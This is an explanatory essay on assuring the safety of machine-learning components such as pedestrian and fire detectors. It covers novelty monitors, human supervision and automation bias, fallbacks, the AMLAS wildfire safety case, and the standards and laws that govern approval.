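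Another layer checks whether the input resembles the training data and switches to a fallback if it doesn't. Abrecht and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring for a car that encounters an unfamiliar sign requiring it to stop. The network may misclassify the sign as one that doesn't require stopping, but a monitor could flag the image as new and make the car slow down.

Most monitors of this kind use the trained network itself. Some measure how far its internal signals are from those it produced on the training data, and others check whether its confidence is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither method measures whether an input is new. For example, a network can have low confidence when shown a blurred picture of a familiar object and high confidence when shown an unfamiliar one.

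In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its internal signals for the two overlapped. A distance-based monitor gave a randomly chosen dog a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar picture only 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

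More data may not fix this. Li and colleagues improved the monitors by over ten percentage points on average by using only the most informative signals. But the signals that best detected one kind of unfamiliar picture worsened detection of other kinds, and an engineer doesn't know in advance which kind will appear.

Shortcuts make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect because the misleading cue is familiar. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a network that has learned to associate grass with dogs. A cat on grass then looks familiar to the network, even though its training data contained no cats. A dog in an unusual place may look less familiar than the cat. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) found that detection became much less reliable as the link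 between the cue and the label in the training data grew stronger.

The car often encounters debris on roads without stripes. If the network responds mainly to the missing stripes, the man with the handcart will look like ordinary debris, so the monitor will not raise an alarm.

Zohrabi and colleagues try to correct this by looking at the training examples that a simple classifier gets wrong. These examples often lack the usual cue, as when a dog is not on grass. The method treats them as separate groups and measures how far a new picture is from the nearest group. Averaged over five sets of pictures, it beat the second-best method by 4.7 percentage points on the same ranking measure. But the method can't find a group of dogs off grass if every dog in the training set is on grass.

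A monitor that raises too many alarms is also dangerous, because each alarm triggers the fallback. Requiring several flags in a row, as with fire detectors, would reduce the number of alarms but slow the response.

### The human supervisor

People did not learn to recognise pedestrians from the car's training pictures, so they are unlikely to share its shortcut. A human supervisor is therefore a more independent check than a second network, but has to notice the error, disagree with the machine and act in time, which is difficult.

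Norman Mackworth studied attention for the British air force in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times each half hour. They missed about one in six double jumps during the first half hour and about one in four after that. A person supervising a good automated system may wait weeks for an error, so their attention could well fall further.

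Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that announced events needing a response. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

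Suppose a trained system makes a dangerous error once in 100 demands. A supervisor who catches 97 percent of these errors reduces the rate to one in 3,300, but one who catches 59 percent reduces it only to one in 240. These catch rates come from students in a laboratory rather than trained operators, so the figures are only a rough guide. But professionals can fail in the same ways, as did the inattentive operator in Tempe and the Patriot crews who had learned to trust their software.

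Even an attentive supervisor may not have enough time to intervene. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. The fastest took about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26. At 65 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 2 seconds and about 750 metres in 26. People might respond faster in an emergency, but they might also steer badly.

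Workload matters for drones as well. If one officer supervises 20 drones and each requests approval every five minutes, the officer has an average of 15 seconds per request. The officer can press a button in that time but can seldom find out who is using a truck. If the screen shows only the drone's picture labelled "army truck", the officer also has little independent evidence to check the label against.

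People supervise a system better when they have another source of information and judge the scene before seeing the system's answer. Inserting occasional fake errors can keep supervisors alert and measure how many they catch. Airport scanners, for example, insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. But when a hazard develops in two seconds, an automatic safeguard has to act before the supervisor does.

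### What the system should do when in doubt

Interlocks, monitors and supervisors can stop a wrong output only if there is something safer to do instead. A safer alternative is easiest to find for an attacking drone and hardest to find for fire suppression in the plant room.

| System | Fallback | When the fallback is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Slow down and stop | In a fast lane, on a railway crossing or beside a fire |
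| Attacking drone | Hold fire | When its own side needs the attack to survive, or the armed drone crashes |
| Missile defence | Hold fire | When the target is a real incoming missile |
| Fire suppression | Hold the gas or release it | Holding if there is a fire, releasing if someone is inside |

Stopping usually protects a pedestrian in front of a car, but it can lead to a collision from behind. As a fallback, the car may have to slow down, leave the freeway and then stop on the shoulder. Even that can be wrong, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it. Holding fire is normally safe for civilians if the drone can also disarm its warhead or return to base before its battery runs out.

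In the plant room, both options can be harmful. Suppose a monitor has rejected the detector's output and the best remaining estimate is a 30 percent probability of fire. With the losses from the earlier example, holding the gas costs 3 in an empty room and 15 in an occupied one, while releasing it costs 1 and 100. If someone is inside 5 percent of the time, the average losses are:

| Fallback | Average loss |
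|---|---|
| Always hold the gas | 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 15 = 3.6 |
| Always release it | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 |
| Release it unless a sensor detects someone | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 100) ≈ 2.1 |

The last row assumes that the sensor detects nine people in ten and never reports someone in an empty room. Even this imperfect sensor is a better fallback than either fixed rule.

But the detector is most likely to behave oddly when someone is working in the room. If the room is occupied in half the cases where the monitor rejects the output, the average loss is 9 from always holding the gas and about 12 from using the sensor. The sensor is then worth using only if it misses fewer than about one person in 40. The owner has to know how often people are present when the monitor rejects the output, as well as how often they are present overall.

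A third option may be to cut the power to the switchgear, which could stop a cable from overheating without releasing any gas. The engineer would first have to check that a power cut couldn't set off the release panel, as one did in Idaho.

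## The safety case and who has to accept it

The owner of the plant room may have test results, an interlock and an estimate of how often people are inside, but none of these shows on its own that the system is safe enough to switch on. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in stated operating conditions, so that someone other than the designers can accept or reject it.

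A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For a gas fire suppression system, the main claim might be that it will never release gas while anyone is in the room. The argument breaks this into two narrower claims: the valves stay locked while a key is missing from the board, and everyone who enters takes a key. The evidence might be tests of the lock and a record of entries. If the record shows contractors following colleagues in without a key, a reader can see that the second claim has failed.

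In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a University of York method for writing a safety case for a learned component. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template argument that the developers fill in with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 items of evidence in all.

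*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a system closer to the one in the plant room, because it looks for fire.

### From hazards to limits

The wildfire system would use eight small satellites. A neural network on each one marks the pixels that show fire in the camera's pictures, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground. The team estimates that NASA's existing service, FIRMS, can take up to about 51 hours to report a fire.

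In the scoping stage, developers identify the hazards of the whole system and decide which of them the network could contribute to. Here the hazards were that fire crews miss a real fire or go to one that doesn't exist. False alerts can take crews away from a real fire, and operators who get too many may start ignoring alerts. The team therefore required the system to locate a fire within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, identify 95 percent of the fires in its pictures, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service. The same limits would suit a system without machine learning.

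At the requirements stage, the team turned these into limits on the network's output. The marked area must extend less than six pixels, or 180 metres, beyond the real fire, since each pixel covers 30 metres. The 95 percent detection rate matches that of FIRMS, which misses 5 percent of fires. FIRMS also reports about 5,000 wildfires in the United States in an average month, of which about 52 are false, so the team allowed the network 52 false detections a month. The three-hour limit still applies to the whole system because it depends mostly on how often a satellite passes.

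The network has to meet its limits across a range of land types, fire sizes, cloud cover and seasons. The University of York's *Defining understanding requirements* excludes fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres, low-intensity fires and anything at night. The 95 percent figure therefore applies only to daytime fires that are already fairly large and hot. Narrowing a claim like this is legitimate, but the fire service has to know about it.

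### Data, training and verification

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the wildfire network, this meant that the images had to match the satellite's own in resolution, colour bands and viewing angle. They also had to cover combinations of all the listed conditions, with and without fires. The labels had to be accurate to within six pixels, and no condition could be badly over- or under-represented.

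Completeness is the data requirement that best guards against shortcuts, because a model trained on pictures of fires in many surroundings is less likely to rely on a background that happens to appear with fire. But it covers only the conditions someone has listed, and the combinations of those multiply quickly. In an AMLAS example, 43 road signs, seven kinds of weather, seven times of day and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. The National Academies point out that a learned component's validity depends on the assumption that its training data vary in every important way, which nobody can check before deployment.

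The team trained the network on satellite pictures of South America from 2018. Automatic rules labelled the pictures, and the team warned that these rules might label intense heat in cities as fire. In the learning stage, the network missed eight fires and raised no false alarms on 1,000 test pictures from the same collection.

For the verification stage, AMLAS requires people independent of the developers to collect new data, keep it hidden from the developers and look for realistic ways to make the network fail. A team from another organisation chose pictures of New Zealand forest, North Dakota farmland, Greater Tokyo, industrial New England and the Canadian prairie. The network failed on every urban picture, with many false detections. It failed on only one of the other pictures, where it put the fire in the wrong place for reasons that are still unclear.

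The labels may explain the urban failures. If hot roofs were labelled as fire, the same mistake by the network would have been scored as correct on the original test set. The researchers did not establish this, and the network may instead have been trained on too few cities. Either way, a handful of independently chosen pictures revealed a fault that 1,000 pictures from the original source had not.

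Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should record urban areas as a limitation of use, although the requirements had included them. This limitation needs a new claim with its own evidence, because someone must now define the urban boundaries and ensure that false alerts from inside them don't reach the fire service.

### The weakest step

The deployment stage requires testing the component inside the larger system and monitoring the assumptions behind the safety case. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector is approved only for daylight could measure the light and hand control back to a driver at dusk. The wildfire network had not yet flown, so the team used real satellite pictures to simulate passes over Oregon.

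The network made 921 detections. FIRMS could not confirm them because its satellites had taken their pictures at different times, so the researchers judged by eye, partly from how bright a blue the hot pixels appeared. They did this three times, with increasing strictness:

| Reading | Missed fires | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

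Misses are well under 5 percent on every reading. False alarms are the weakest part of the case. The researchers write that the critical reading "marginally missed" the limit of 52, but its result of 96 is nearly twice that limit.

The limit also isn't comparable with the count, because it comes from a month of detections across the United States, while the test covered some simulated passes over Oregon. If one in 25 of the country's detections were in Oregon, FIRMS would raise about two false alarms a month there, and the new system could raise 25 times as many and still meet its requirement. About 1 percent of FIRMS's detections are false, compared with about 3 percent of the network's on the moderate reading and 10 percent on the critical one. Only the generous reading supports the claim that the network is no worse than FIRMS.

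The fire service can check the alerts against other reports before it sends anyone, so this doesn't make them dangerous. But the error arose when someone turned a hazard into a number, before any training. In *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management* (Hawkins, 2023), the lead researcher says the hardest parts of such a safety case are specifying the requirements and showing that the data are sufficient.

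### If the detector released a suppressant

Suppose a developer retrained the network on footage of plant rooms and connected it to the carbon dioxide cylinders. All the evidence about data would have to be collected again, and several claims would change:

| Subject | Claim for a fire alert | Claim for a gas release |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | No more than the existing service | So rare that they almost never release gas on a person |
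| People nearby | Crews check the alert before acting | No gas comes out while anyone is inside |
| Timing | Within three hours | Soon enough to stop the fire, late enough for people to leave |
| Equipment | The message arrives | The valves open on command and never without one |
| Loss of the detector | Other sources report the fire | There is a safe fallback for an occupied room and an empty one |

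The old limit of 52 false detections a month allows 624 a year. If someone is in the room for half of them and an occupancy sensor misses one person in ten, the system will release gas on people about 31 times a year.

The owner should work backwards from the harm instead. To accept one such release in 10,000 years, with the same sensor, the owner could allow only one false detection every 500 years:

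0.0001 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.002 a year.

If an alarm and a delay let 99 people in 100 escape, the limit would relax to one every five years, provided the alarm doesn't tend to fail when the sensor does. A false-alarm rate that is tolerable when people check each alert may therefore not be tolerable when the system releases the gas automatically.

### Whether a safety case can be trusted

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases in general have this weakness, because asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency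 to look for support for what one already believes. She would have them look for ways the system could be dangerous.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more focused on risks, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". The AMLAS verification stage partly answers Leveson's objection, because it assigns people who did not build the network to try to break it. Hawkins adds that writing the argument down makes it easier for assessors and regulators to challenge.

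The wildfire case provides evidence for both sides. Outsiders found the failure in cities, and any reader can see the problem with the limit of 52 because the researchers wrote down where it came from. Yet the researchers call their safety case compelling, even though the network missed one of its requirements on their own strictest reading.

Critics also object that a case can rest on assumptions nobody has tested. AMLAS assumes that someone else has identified the right requirements for the whole system, and leaves the proof of that to a larger safety case. In one of its examples, a pedestrian detector is too unreliable on single pictures, so the car uses the majority result from several in a row. If the detector were right 80 percent of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of five pictures would be right 94 percent of the time. But errors caused by a shortcut, such as relying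 on painted stripes, are not independent.

Developers can keep testing the assumptions behind a safety case while the system is in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes a safety case in which they update key estimates during operation. This can reveal a wrong assumption, but people are exposed to the risk in the meantime.

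### What the standards ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) defines its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from equipment that has no fault but is still inadequate. It provides a general framework for the safety argument and leaves the manufacturer to justify what counts as unreasonable. A second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

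ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to support such a claim. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods in detail, such as the deep neural networks usually used to detect pedestrians. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. In June, the German standards institute DIN started a project for a companion document, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

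UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case for the whole product and has long lists of what the case must address, but it does not require particular tests or set a maximum accident rate. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who examined the Cruise crash, led the drafting.

For industrial equipment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, as in the plant room; a conventional safety function for a machine that AI controls; and AI used to design safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

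Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will set these requirements. According to DIN's notice for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, engineers are to use them together with existing functional safety standards, including IEC 61508. BSI, the British standards body, says the series also considers how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

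A company can follow all of these documents and still deploy a network that relies on a shortcut, because no known test can prove that a network has none. The standards make this risk harder to overlook, but they don't specify how much doubt a regulator should accept.

### Who decides under the law

The EU's AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that certain other EU laws require an outside body to check. Safety components of critical infrastructure are also high-risk, and the Act's preamble includes systems controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres as an example. A detector like the one in the plant room could therefore count as high-risk if the room served a data centre.

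The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, allow for human oversight and use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The Act does not apply to military systems, and it largely leaves cars to vehicle law.

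The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. If it does not, the rule would not cover most of the detectors discussed here, even though they can rely on shortcuts as easily as a network that keeps learning.

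In the EU, a public authority must approve a fully automated vehicle, after examining the manufacturer's safety management and test results. The 2022 rules give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/p rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show directly that a vehicle meets this limit. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed the text of a broader global regulation on automated driving, which would require manufacturers to present a safety case.

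The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the government responsible for authorising self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

In the EU and Britain, a public authority must accept the safety evidence before a self-driving car goes on public roads. The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which sets out how well driving software must drive, so the company largely decides whether its own evidence is good enough. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears later, and states can restrict where driverless cars operate, as California did with Waymo on freeways.

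### Better than whom?

AMLAS lists several sources for an acceptance criterion, including an existing system, existing standards and the views of experts and users. For driverless cars, people disagree mainly over three tests.

One proposed standard is that a self-driving car should be safer than the average human driver. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, argued for this in 2017. Their simulations suggested that putting cars on the road when they are just 10 percent safer than average would usually save more lives than waiting for near-perfect ones, partly because the cars improve with use. But the human average includes drunk drivers, and a car that beats it can still have a fault that endangers a small group, such as people working behind cones.

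British law sets a higher standard, requiring the principles for authorising vehicles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". For cars cutting in on a motorway, UN Regulation 157 describes a similar driver, who takes about 1.15 seconds to recognise a risk and start braking, and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g. At 50 km/h, that driver needs about 33 metres to stop.

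Under this model, the careful driver on the city street hits the man with the handcart when he steps out 25 metres ahead, while the car with the simple distance monitor would stop in time. A standard based on human reactions can therefore be too lenient where machines are naturally better. It can also be hard to apply where they are worse, because a reaction time doesn't account for mistaking a man for debris.

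A third test is that the car should have no known systematic fault. American recall law applies nearly the same test to cars already on the road, since a low average crash rate does not excuse a safety defect. Waymo recalled its cars over how they behaved around school buses, even though it reported that they injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers did. The case for this test is that someone could remove a known fault, and that the risk from it often falls on people who get no benefit from the car.

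Applied strictly, though, the test would keep almost every car off the road, including cars that would save lives. It also gives companies a reason not to look for faults, because a fault that nobody has found doesn't count. A more workable version would require companies to search for systematic faults and either fix each one or keep the car out of the conditions that cause it. The wildfire team did the latter when it ruled out cities.

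A regulator could combine these tests, requiring a fleet to beat the average driver overall, match a careful driver in listed situations, and stay out of conditions where it has an unresolved fault. The hypothetical robotaxi fleet with 79 percent fewer serious crashes would pass the comparison with the average driver, but it would still have to stay off freeways until it could recognise closed lanes.

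### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies found in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions and rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. The Academies want components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their intended operating conditions. They also accept that learned components will never be perfect, so the rest of the system has to allow for errors.

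The study recommends that a system detect situations it wasn't trained for, so that engineers can collect data on them and retrain it. That is sensible, but every retraining produces a new version, and the safety case has to show which of the old evidence still applies. The study covers what was known at the end of 2024. Some of the guidance it calls for has appeared since, but the requirements for industrial functions are still in preparation.

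The National Academies attribute much of the problem to differences in method and culture between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. Researchers mostly improve the performance of single components, while safety engineers expect parts that they can interpret and trace back to requirements. The Academies call for a new engineering discipline that draws on both.

They also write that the decision to use a new technology is ultimately up to its users, who need information about its data, tests and performance. Someone buying a car or a fire suppression system can make that decision, but the man with the handcart and the technician bear much of the risk without choosing the product. They depend on regulators and on what companies disclose.

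The National Academies' most useful recommendation may be to have an independent body analyse the causes of failures in use, including near misses, and to make upgrades that remove known causes compulsory. The 11 Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes after the first freeway recall hit nobody, so those incidents count as near misses. An independent body with access to the recordings could find out why the cars drove in.
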